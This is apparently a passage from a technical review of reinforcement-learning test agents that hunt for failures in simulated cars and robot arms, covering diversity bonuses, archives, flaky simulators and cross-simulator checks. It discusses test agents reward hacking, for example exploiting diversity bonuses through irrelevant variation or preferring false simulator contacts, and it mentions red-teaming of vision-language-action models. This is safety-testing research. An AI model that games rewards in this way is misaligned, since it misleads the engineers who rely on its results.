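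On a simulated two-lane highway, 0.32% of the runs ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the rates for all crash types matched those in natural traffic to within the test's precision, and the method needed about 2,100 times fewer runs. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other.

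"Unbiased" here means unbiased relative to the simulated natural traffic. If the model gives emergency braking at 8 m/s² a probability of zero, no weight can correct for its absence, and the estimated crash rate will leave out every crash such braking would have caused.

### What staying near normal behaviour guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues studied in general terms why keeping an agent close to normal behaviour should prevent reward hacking. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, under which the written reward and the true objective are correlated, with correlation $r$. Hacking happens when the agent moves to situations where this correlation breaks down. If $G$ stands for the gain over the base policy, in standard deviations, they prove that

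$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{reward}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often the agent reaches each combination of situation and action to how often the base policy does, averaged over the agent's behaviour, minus 1. The agent must never reach a combination that the base policy never reaches.

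A testing example shows how this works, treating each run as a single choice. Suppose one natural run in 1,000 ends in a crash, and a quarter of those crashes are valid failures. The reward pays for every crash, but the testers want valid ones, so the correlation is about 0.5. Two agents both raise the crash rate to 50%:

| How the agent raises the crash rate | Gain in reward | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain |
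|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes in their natural proportions | 15.8 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Only invalid crashes | 15.8 | 18.2 | about 0 |

Both agents earn the same reward, but the second strays further from normal traffic and has no guarantee. An agent that maximises the reward minus a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ would prefer the first agent's strategy.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the true result but does not guarantee that the agent can improve on the base policy. Testers would also need to know the correlation, which is hard to estimate when valid failures are rare.

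The researchers also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a floor. Slightly unusual actions can add up to a very unusual situation, such as when a pedestrian drifts a few centimetres at every step and ends up in front of a car. The likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing is of this kind because it directly penalizes only unlikely actions, not unlikely situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on versions of three tasks from Pan and colleagues: traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The table shows the median true result across five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

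| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward, no limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Best limit on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Best limit on situations reached | −1.2 | −10.2 | −47.6 |
| True objective as the reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Either limit prevented the disasters in the first row. Only the limit on situations clearly improved on the base policy in all three tasks. But the researchers chose the strength of each limit by looking at the true result, which testers usually cannot do, and none of the agents was testing a robot.

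### Finding out what a limit hides

When testers apply a validity rule after the search, people can review the crashes it rejects. A constraint prevents the agent from producing those crashes, so testers have to look deliberately for any hazards it hides.

One way to check whether a limit is affecting the results is to record how close each failure came to it. If most failures happen at the maximum walking speed or the hardest permitted braking, testers should move that limit and run the search again. In the car-following example, raising the braking limit from 4 to 8 m/s² would expose the short gap. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* describes a test agent with an adjustable difficulty factor, set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At the lowest setting, the surrounding traffic had little effect on the tested car, so testing only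 at that setting would have shown almost nothing about how the car copes with danger.

As with a strict validity rule, testers can also run a second, looser agent, with only the physical bounds and no model of normal behaviour. If the extra attributable failures it finds share a pattern, such as hard braking by the car in front, testers know which limit to loosen.

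## Getting different failures instead of one failure many times

Loosening a limit lets a test agent reach more kinds of failure, but its reward does not encourage it to look for them. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or a pattern of events. A thousand crashes of one mode give engineers little more to work on than a single crash.

### Why the agent settles on one failure

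Suppose a simulated car has two faults. It brakes late for people who step out from behind a parked van, and it loses track of cyclists at dusk. The test agent earns 1 point per run for exposing either fault and nothing otherwise. An agent that always exposes the braking fault scores as well as one that alternates between the two. The reward correctly goes only to valid failures, but it gives the agent no reason to look for both faults.

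Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, proved this for language models that learn mathematics from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, whether it uses one of them or all of them. The researchers also explain why training tends to end with one. The agent makes a batch of $K$ attempts and reinforces every success equally, so a success that occurs more often receives more reinforcement. For two successes with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the expected change at each update is

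$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A^{+}$ is the advantage that all successes share. Whichever success is ahead pulls further ahead, and it does so faster as the gap widens.

In a batch of 64 test runs, a failure with a 10% probability occurs about six times and one with a 5% probability about three times. If the second failure's probability falls to 0.1%, only about 6% of batches contain it. The agent then almost never receives a reward for it and is unlikely to learn to produce it again.

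Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with three correct answers. Training collapsed onto one answer even when all three started with equal probabilities, and which one it was depended on chance in the early batches. Their formula describes a policy with a separate preference for each answer. A neural network that steers a pedestrian step by step is more complicated, but it also learns from its own runs, so the same feedback can occur.

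Adaptive stress testing favours likelier failures, so it pushes the policy even more strongly towards repeating a single failure. If the penalty for unlikely actions is 5 points for the van failure and 8 for the cyclist failure, the best policy never produces the cyclist failure.

When chance determines which failure the training finds, restarting it with a new random seed is a simple remedy. If three failures are equally likely, five runs with different seeds find 2.6 of them on average. Restarts help less in adaptive stress testing, where every successful search converges toward the same failure.

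Variety also makes the agent more useful after a repair. Lochab and colleagues proved that spreading probability evenly over the correct answers is the best protection if some of them stop working. In robot testing, a correct answer is a way to make the robot fail, and it stops working when engineers fix the fault behind it. An agent that used three faults equally still has two after one is fixed, so it doesn't have to start again as it would if it had relied on that fault alone.

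### A bonus for unfamiliar trajectories

In the study that added RSS to adaptive stress testing, Corso and colleagues also tried a diversity bonus. Instead of zero, a failure then earns

$$\frac{w}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}D(\tau,\tau_i),\qquad D(\tau,\tau_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert c_j-c_j^{(i)}\right\rVert$$

Here $\tau$ is the new trajectory and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_\mu$ are the best failures so far, up to a number the testers choose. The program cuts each trajectory into $n$ segments and finds the centre $c_j$ of each one. The dissimilarity $D$ is the average distance between matching centres, and the weight $w$ sets how much variety counts relative to likelihood. For the first failure, $\mu$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so testers must set that bonus themselves.

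The researchers simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk, one 17 m behind the other, at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s. Two pedestrians started to cross from opposite sides. A failure occurred if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car came within half a metre of the lead car. A tree search looked for failures with and without the bonus and returned the 25 with the highest reward.

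| Type of failure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

Without the bonus for variety, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved towards it, so the car was not at fault. With the bonus, ten of the 25 failures may reveal weaknesses in how the cars drive, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15. Rewarding variety does not rule out such failures, because a pedestrian can walk into a stationary car along many different paths, and each new path earns a bonus.

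The comparison also mixes two effects, because the bonus changes both where the search looks and how the failures are ranked, which determines the list of 25. The search without the bonus may have found a few car-induced failures that scored too low to make the list. Corso and colleagues include no repeated runs in their tables, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They suggest combining the bonus with the RSS rule in future work, which would directly address the 15 invalid failures.

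### What the distance rewards

Average distance between paths is a poor guide to whether two failures have different causes. Take a car that brakes late and hits a pedestrian, and describe its path by three points, in metres: (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0). Compare this failure with two others:

| New failure | Path | Distance at each point | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same late braking, one lane over | (0, 3), (5, 3), (10, 3) | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
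| New fault, a late swerve | (0, 0), (5, 0), (10, 0.9) | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.3 |

The repeated fault gets ten times the bonus of the new one. Measuring the car's position relative to the pedestrian would fix this example. If the car and pedestrian both move over by 3 m, the repeat scores zero, while the swerve still scores 0.3. But relative positions can hide a fault that depends on the place, such as one caused by a faded lane marking.

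Dividing trajectories into segments removes some information about speed. If a car follows the same path at half the speed, twice as many points are recorded, but the centres of the segments hardly move. Comparing two crashes on the same path at constant speeds of 5 and 10 m/s can therefore give a score close to zero, even though only the second may exceed what the brakes can handle.

Averaging over all earlier failures can also give a repeated failure the same bonus as a new one. Suppose the list holds two failures that lie 10 m apart under this measure. An exact repeat of either one has an average distance of (0 + 10)/2 = 5, the same as a failure halfway between them. The agent gets the largest bonus by moving outwards, beyond both. If the bonus instead uses the distance to the *nearest* earlier failure, it is 0 for a repeat and 5 for the halfway failure.

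### Novelty, curiosity and repeat penalties

*Novelty search* rewards this kind of nearest-neighbour distance, and in its pure form it rewards nothing else. A *curiosity reward* instead favours outcomes that the agent's own model failed to predict. In robot testing, a curious agent may become stuck on sensor noise, because random noise stays unpredictable however long the agent trains.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple penalty to discourage repetition. It trains a test agent to find conditions that make robot arms fail at lifting, stacking and placing objects. The agent changes things such as the table's colour or the lighting. It earns points for a failure but loses 5 points for each consecutive repeat of the same change. An agent can avoid this penalty by alternating between two changes, so the penalty discourages only immediate repetition.

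The learning algorithm, PPO, also received extra reward for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Over 21 possible changes, PPO reached an entropy of 2.88, higher than the two other algorithms the researchers tried. If they used natural logarithms, 2.88 is equivalent to an even choice among about 18 changes ($e^{2.88}\approx 18$), and an agent that chose uniformly at random would reach the maximum of 3.04. High entropy therefore shows that the agent explored widely, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the agent found.

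Low entropy in the agent's choices is also ambiguous. Sagar and colleagues use those choices to infer where the robot fails, so a robot with few weaknesses should produce low entropy. But an agent that keeps repeating one failure would also produce low entropy, making a robot with many weaknesses look robust.

Their ablations tested the *embedding*, the numerical space in which the agent searches and where conditions with similar outcomes lie close together. Combining images with text and training the space to pull similar outcomes together separated the conditions best. The main ablations left the repeat penalty in place, so its contribution is unknown. A downstream result suggests that retraining on a short list of well-chosen failures can work better than retraining on a long one. Retraining a lifting robot on the failures that the agent ranked highest raised its accuracy from 68% to 93%,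 while retraining on all known failures raised it to 85%.

*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to generate instructions that make robots fail. The robots are controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Tong, He and colleagues note that ordinary test agents collapse onto trivial or repetitive failures, and they base their method on the value of a uniform policy, which picks every option equally often. This should weaken the feedback that Lochab and colleagues describe, because the estimates depend less on what the agent already favours. The generated instructions cut the average success rate of two models from 93% to 6%. That drop doesn't show that the failures were varied, because an agent with a single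 reliable trick could cause it too.

### Archives of the best failure in each category

*Quality diversity* optimisation methods fill an *archive*, which divides the possible failures into cells and keeps the highest-quality one in each. *Quality* here means how badly the system under test performs. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applied the idea to shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a movement together.

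Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched for simulated surroundings in which a robot arm fails to pick up and place objects. Their method, Q-DEG, maximises

$$\sum_{\text{cells}}\;\max_{\text{environments in the cell}}\;P(\text{failure})$$

Suppose one cell holds an environment with a failure rate of 75%. Finding a second environment in that cell with a rate of 70% adds nothing to the total, but finding one with a rate of 25% in an empty cell adds 0.25. Repeating a failure with small variations therefore adds nothing if the variations fall in the same cell.

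The results depend heavily on how testers draw the cells. Zhao and colleagues took the activity inside the robot's neural network just before it chooses its first movement and reduced it to two numbers, which kept about half of the variation. They then divided the range of these numbers into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Surroundings that the network represents in the same way share a cell, even if they look different to a person.

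Q-DEG uses an evolutionary search over 25 settings, such as object positions, camera angle, lighting and table colour. Zhao and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models, comparing Q-DEG with the same kind of search rewarded only for failure and with random changes around the normal settings. On two of the models, the failure-only search found about as many usable failures as Q-DEG, but its failures clustered around a few configurations. On the third and most robust model, Q-DEG found more failures and more varied ones. The researchers think that unusual environments led Q-DEG to failures that a direct search missed.

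Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling uniformly over the full range of settings. This produced varied environments, but the models failed in almost all of them, and for one model no environment met the condition that the robot succeed at least once in four attempts. Like a validity rule, this condition removes impossible tasks. It also removes environments that expose real weaknesses, because any environment where all four attempts fail scores zero. A robot that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all four attempts by chance in 32% of cases, and a fault that makes the robot fail every time never counts. The condition suited Zhao and colleagues because they wanted successful attempts to train on. Safety testers should keep the environments it rejects and check whether another robot can do the task there.

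Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, whose archive serves a different purpose. It stores promising points in a run so that the agent can return to them and explore from there. They labelled each cell in the archive with the time step and the rounded action, and chose cells more often if they had high estimated value or few visits. This let the agent find crosswalk collisions without a distance reward, in scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none.

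Those cells describe the test agent's actions but not the situation in which it took them. If the pedestrian speeds up at step 20, the run falls into the same cell whether the car is 3 m or 30 m away. A second phase then improves the best failure by searching near it, so the method still returns one likely failure. Testers who want several could keep every failure from the first phase and improve one from each failure mode.

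### Sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood

Testers can also sample failures instead of searching for the one with the highest reward. Suppose a car has three failure modes, which occur 6, 3 and 1 times per million natural runs. Adaptive stress testing converges on one of them. A sampler that draws from the natural distribution of failures returns the three modes in 60%, 30% and 10% of its samples. Engineers can use these proportions to decide which mode to fix first.

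Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sampled in this way for a balanced pendulum, a car at a crosswalk and a lunar lander. Their program computes how small changes in the disturbances would change the outcome and uses these gradients to move towards failures. A safe run has zero probability under the distribution of failures, so it would offer no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore soften the boundary and score each run as

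$$\log p(\text{run})-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\varepsilon}$$

up to a constant, where $\Delta$ is the distance to failure and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

This softening lets near misses back into the sample. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a run that ends 0.3 m short of a collision loses 0.45 points, so it keeps 64% of its weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it loses 4.5 points and keeps about 1%. Testers need to discard the safe runs afterwards. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves fewer to discard but makes the search harder.

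The sampler can still get stuck in one failure mode, so Delecki and colleagues ran 10 or 20 separate chains of samples from different starting points. If the chains never cross between modes, the starting points determine how many samples each mode receives. The samples may then cover every mode, but they no longer reflect the 60/30/10 split.

In all three systems, the method covered more of the space of disturbances than the alternatives did. But it requires a simulator that can supply gradients, which rules out many of the simulators testers use for realistic traffic.

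### Measuring variety

Counting *categories* is the easiest measure to interpret. Corso and colleagues counted three categories of failure, and Huck and colleagues sorted factory collisions into up to nine. Entropy also accounts for how evenly the failures are spread across categories, which a count does not. By this measure, the crosswalk failures, split 15, 4 and 6, are as varied as 2.6 equally common categories, compared with 1 category without the bonus.

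Categories can also favour the method that targets them. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, built an archive with one cell for each of eight instruction styles, such as slang or needless adverbs. They compared their method, Q-DIG, with plain rephrasing and with Embodied Red Teaming, an earlier method that looks for failures without target styles. On simulated household tasks, the results were:

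| Method | Share of the eight styles | Variety in wording (BLEU-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-DIG | 0.97 | 0.947 |
| Embodied Red Teaming | 0.33 | 0.951 |
| Rephrasing | 0.36 | 0.963 |

Q-DIG is about three times as varied as the other methods by the first measure, but slightly less varied than all of them by the second. Q-DIG received the eight styles as targets, so the first measure mostly shows that it followed them. The styles also describe the instructions rather than the failures, so the robot may fail for the same reason under all eight.

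Retraining the robot is a test that does not depend on either measure, since training on varied failures should help it with instructions it has not seen. One model succeeded in 49% of the tests on average after retraining on Q-DIG's instructions, and in 37% after retraining on instructions from Embodied Red Teaming. A second model did equally well with both, and a third did better with Embodied Red Teaming (87% against 82%). Zhao and colleagues found a more consistent benefit for Q-DEG. Models retrained with it had the highest average success in all three cases, although in one case the lead over the failure-only search was under two percentage points.

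*Clustering* doesn't require categories defined in advance. A program groups similar failures and counts the groups, as Humeniuk and colleagues did for highway crashes. The count depends on the features used to compare failures and on how similar two failures must be to share a group, so a comparison of methods has to use the same grouping rule for all of them.

Another common measure is the average distance between all pairs of failures, which Zhao and colleagues computed from images of the starting scene. This average can be higher for two faults repeated fifty times each than for failures in a hundred different situations. For example, it is 0.51 for two tight clusters of fifty failures each, 1 unit apart, but 0.34 for a hundred failures spread evenly along the same unit.

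*Coverage* measures avoid this by asking how much of a space the failures reach. Delecki and colleagues lay a grid with spacing $g$ over the possible disturbances and compute

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_j}{g}\right)$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest failure. Take five grid points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with failures at 0 and 0.5. The coverage is 0.3. Another failure at 0.4 leaves it unchanged, while one at 3 raises it to 0.5. Even a perfect search may stay below 1, because some disturbances never cause a failure. And if testers measure coverage with the signals that guided the search, as in ScenePilot's ablation, the winner may simply have learned the measure.

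### How a diversity bonus invites reward hacking

An agent can exploit a diversity bonus, like any other reward, when the bonus measures something different from what testers mean by variety. It usually does this by varying something unrelated to the fault. The clearest examples come from language models. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that agents trained to attack other language models satisfied their diversity bonuses by rewording a few strategies. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar outcome in mathematical reasoning, where a method that favoured answers with dissimilar text produced examples that differed largely in style and voice.

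An agent testing a robot can make the same failure look different by changing irrelevant details. It can move a crash one lane over, recolour the table, or have the pedestrian wander about before stepping into the road. Zhao and colleagues measured variety from images, so a new table colour may count as variety even if the arm misses the bowl for the same reason. They limited this risk by guiding the search with the robot's internal activity and using the image measure only for evaluation.

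Testers can check a dissimilarity measure before training on it. They take a known failure, change only details that should not matter, and compute the dissimilarity between the two versions. They then compute it between two failures that engineers have traced to different causes. If the first value is as large as the second, as in the three-point example, the bonus will mostly reward irrelevant variation.

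The features should describe how the failure happened, such as which object the robot struck, the relative speed at impact, when it began to brake, or which safety rule it broke first. Capping the bonus also helps because the agent then gains nothing by pushing a difference to extremes. Giving the bonus only for valid failures removes the incentive to find new variations of invalid ones, such as a pedestrian running into a parked car.

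Because the bonus depends on earlier failures, the same crash can earn 3 points today and nothing tomorrow. As with a running maximum, the agent cannot learn to predict this difference unless it observes what the reward depends on. Testers can include a summary of the archive in the state, or freeze the archive for a few thousand episodes at a time to keep the reward stable between updates.

### Comparing methods at the same cost

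A method that runs longer usually finds more failures, and more failures tend to fall into more categories. Comparisons of variety therefore mean little unless every method gets the same budget. Four of the comparisons fixed some version of it:

| Comparison | Same for each method | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory bonus and ordinary reward (Corso and colleagues) | Iterations of the tree search | None tabulated |
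| Q-DEG, failure-only search and random changes (Zhao and colleagues) | 3,200 robot runs | 3 trials |
| Q-DIG and Embodied Red Teaming (Srikanth and colleagues) | Iterations and instructions per iteration | 4 runs |
| Gradient-based sampling and two alternatives (Delecki and colleagues) | 10,000 or 20,000 samples | 10 or 20 chains |

Only Zhao and colleagues state their comparison's budget directly in runs of the system under test. In the last row, the same number of samples requires different amounts of simulation, because plain random sampling simulates one run per sample, the gradient-based method usually simulates several, and the remaining alternative tracks 1,000 candidate runs at once. Delecki and colleagues also report computing time, which is a fairer basis for choosing among these methods.

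None of the four studies compares a reinforcement learning agent with and without a diversity bonus over repeated runs with equal resources. The gains from archives were found in evolutionary search and language models, and the one test of a bonus in adaptive stress testing used tree search.

Any such comparison should include a method that does not learn. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes one that places each new test in the least-tested part of the range of starting conditions, beginning with those that make the task hardest. On standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, this gave more varied tests than random choice and cut testing effort by more than half. The method suits failures that depend on how a run starts. Because it does not react during the run, it would miss a crash that requires a pedestrian to hesitate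 at the right moment.

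## Ruling out failures caused by the simulator

A diversity bonus rewards any failure that looks new, including one that happens only because the simulator is wrong. A well-written reward has the same weakness, because it depends on simulated positions and speeds. Limits on acceleration stop the test agent from making impossible moves, but they don't correct errors in the simulated brakes, sensors or collision checks.

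Even small simulator errors can cause failures that would not happen on the real car. The car in the earlier illustration travels at 10 m/s and needs about 12.1 m to stop. If the simulator delivers each camera image 0.15 seconds late, the car needs another 1.5 m and hits a person who steps out 13 m ahead. The real car would have stopped. A reference driver with the same reaction time and brakes, reading positions directly from the simulator, would also stop, so the crash would count as an attributable failure. Collision checks can also record false hits. If the box that detects contact extends 20 cm beyond the car's body, a pedestrian who passes 10 cm away counts as hit.

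### Why a learning agent may find more simulator faults

Suppose 1 in 1,000 random runs exposes a real braking fault and 1 in 10,000 triggers a false contact. Ten thousand random runs would then produce about ten real failures and one false one.

If both failures earn the same reward, a learning agent that has found both does best by pursuing the one it can cause more reliably. For example, if it can cause the braking failure in 60% of episodes and the false contact in 95%, its best policy produces only false contacts. Simulator faults may often be the more reliable option, because good driving does not always prevent them.

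The game-testing agent that learned to walk through a wall exploited a fault of this kind. But the evidence on robot simulators comes largely from random and evolutionary test generators, so it is not yet known how much more often a learning agent would exploit such faults.

### Four checks

Testers can check a failure in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | If the failure recurs | If it does not recur |
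|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the same seed | It was not a one-off, but the simulator may make the same error every time | Noise or timing affects the result, so testers should estimate how often it fails |
| Repeat with small changes | It covers a range of conditions | It lies near a boundary or depends on a numerical detail |
| Replay in a second simulator | An error specific to one simulator is less likely | Either simulator may be wrong, or only one may model the cause |
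| Reproduce on hardware | The real system fails under the tested conditions | The simulator may be wrong, or the conditions may not match |

For the first check, testers need the starting state, the random seed and every action the test agent took. They should replay the recorded actions instead of running the policy again, since a policy that chooses at random may act differently.

Replaying recorded actions in another simulator can fail to reproduce a crash just because the timing differs slightly. For example, if the car arrives a little earlier, the recorded pedestrian crosses behind it. Testers can then let the trained policy react instead of replaying the recorded actions, or search briefly for a similar crash with slightly different timing.

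### Repeating the failure with the same seed

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same settings. Fixing the simulator's random seed does not guarantee identical runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics computation, image rendering and concurrent processes among the reasons results vary.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are. They randomly generated tests for two driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, fixed the sources of randomness they could control, and ran every test ten times. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The table shows the requirement with the most flaky tests in each set-up.

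| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (a single neural network) | 100 | 40% |
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | 6% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

The first and last rows use the same simulator and driver. On lane keeping, the only requirement they share, 67% of the tests were flaky in town and 1% on the empty road. Testers have to measure flakiness in their own set-up, because it can vary this widely even with the same simulator and driver.

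Two of the researchers then watched all ten repeats of 40 tests whose results varied between repeats. Only one test showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, for instance by spinning around. The other 28 showed plausible driving with different outcomes, such as a car hitting another vehicle in only some of the repeats.

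Discarding all flaky tests can hide real hazards. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a dataset that excludes the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. A car that hits a cyclist in one run out of ten is dangerous if the variation between runs resembles real sensor noise, but the crash may be a false alarm if the variation comes from poor synchronisation between the simulator and the controller. Amini and colleagues did not determine what caused the flakiness in their tests.

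Flakiness also inflates failure counts when testers keep only the worst result. With one run per test, Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests. Keeping the worst of ten runs raised the count to 66 and required ten times as many simulation runs. (The equivalent counts for CARLA's autopilot, 0 and 645, are hard to reconcile with its flakiness rate. Only 66 of its 1,000 tests gave mixed verdicts on this requirement, so most of the 645 should also have failed in a single run.) An archive that stores the worst failure in each cell has the same bias, so testers should rerun a failure before storing it.

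In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to separate consistent failures from occasional ones. They did not use a learning tester. They simulated a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in 5,480 configurations with different maps, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings, and ran each configuration 20 times. In the safety tests, 94% of the failed runs came from configurations that failed every time, compared with 33% in the robustness tests, which checked how well the robot tracked its own position despite noisy or missing sensor data. With 20 runs, the estimate of a failure rate near 50% is accurate to within about 22 percentage points, which is enough to tell a configuration that nearly always fails from one that rarely does.

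Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that occurs every time. The safety rule in this study treats each square obstacle as a circle through its corners, so the robot's centre must stay at least about 0.77 m from the centre of an obstacle 0.8 m wide. A robot that passes 20 cm from a flat side therefore fails every repeat of the test, even though it needs only 5 cm to stop.

### Repeating it with small changes

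Testers can move a pedestrian by a few centimetres, shift an action by a tenth of a second, or halve the physics time step without changing the controller's update rate. If halving the step removes the crash, a numerical error is a likely cause.

Some changes can test a suspected cause of a failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes cars in BeamNG that often switched lanes after a sharp curve near the end of the road. The researchers did not see this in the other two simulators, and they suspect that the end of the road played a part. Extending the road would be a quick way to check.

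The same study trained a program to predict where simulators would disagree. For one lane-keeping system, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads where it passed and the roads where it failed. A failure that persists after small changes to the test is therefore probably more likely to transfer, but checking for this can mislead. An oversized contact box produces false crashes wherever the pedestrian walks, and a genuine fault may appear only with exact timing.

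### Replaying it in a second simulator

Borg and colleagues ran many tests of a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The simulators gave inconsistent results, including on safety violations, according to *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023).

Biagiola and colleagues combined two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, as "digital siblings". An evolutionary search generated 10,260 road tests for three lane-keeping systems, and the researchers also ran each simulator's tests in the other. They grouped the roads by curvature and number of turns, then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. If a system always fails on one group of roads in one simulator and never in the other, the combined rate is zero.

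They compared these predictions with results from a third simulator, which modelled a 1:16-scale electric car, rather than with the physical car itself. Each lane-keeping system had one version trained on simulated images and one on images made to look real, which gave six comparisons. In four of them, combining the two simulators predicted failures better than using either alone. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the gain in those four was only 0.015 to 0.055 over the better simulator but reached almost 0.2 over the worse one, so combining them mainly protects against choosing the worse simulator.

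The ensemble study instead ran each road in two simulators during a genetic search and favoured roads on which the two agreed. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and accepted only those that recurred every time. On average, 70% passed this check, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because failures found in a single simulator had to recur in two new simulators, while the others had to recur in only one.

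The best pair of simulators also depended on the tested system. With BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of a small self-driving car kit, 98% to 99% of the sampled failures passed the check for two lane-keeping systems, but only about 26% did for the third. For one system, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many confirmed failures as the best pair, so searching in one simulator and checking the failures afterwards can be enough.

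A failure that occurs in 80% of runs passes the five-out-of-five rule only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). Testers who want to keep such failures should record the failure rate in each simulator instead of a single verdict.

### What agreement costs

Suppose a search produces 100 genuine failures and 100 false ones. A second simulator reproduces 80% of the genuine failures and 10% of the false ones, and a third independently reproduces them at the same rates.

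| Simulators that must agree | Genuine failures kept | False failures kept | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 98% |

The third simulator removes 9 false alarms but also discards 16 genuine failures. It would remove fewer false alarms if the simulators shared an error, such as the same simplified tyre model.

Real simulators can agree far less often about failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but most of these matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about ten.

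According to the study's text, the simple simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the reported precision and recall imply the opposite. Either way, no more than about a quarter of one simulator's failures also occurred in the other. For the pair with 62% agreement, the figures imply that about 26% of scenarios failed in one simulator and 15% in the other. If the two simulators' results were unrelated, about 4% of scenarios would fail in both, which is more than the 1.7% observed.

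This matters for reinforcement learning because it needs many episodes, which makes a fast simulator attractive. For the second driving system, a test took about 80 seconds in the simple simulator and 320 seconds in the detailed one, including the search's own computation. On one machine, 20,000 training episodes would take 18 days in the simple simulator or 74 days in the detailed one. Replaying 100 failures five times each in the detailed simulator would take less than two days.

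Replaying failures in the detailed simulator removes false alarms but cannot recover failures that the fast, simple simulator did not produce. In three hours of testing emergency braking, a genetic search in the simple simulator found an average of 17 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. The same search in the detailed simulator found 76.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree. Their search used the simple simulator in those cases and the detailed one otherwise. It found 247 confirmed failures in the same three hours, after a one-time 7.4 hours of collecting training data for that driving system. But when the researchers reran a sample of the simple simulator's passes in the detailed one, 20% failed for that driving system and 16% for the second. Testers who use such a predictor should keep rerunning a random sample of passes in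 the detailed simulator.

### When a failure does not transfer

A failure that disappears in the second simulator may still be real. In the first simulator, the car from the illustration brakes at 7 m/s², needs 12.1 m to stop and hits a person who steps out 11.7 m ahead. In the second, it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 11.25 m, 45 cm short of the person. On a damp road that allows only 6 m/s², it would need 13.3 m and hit the person.

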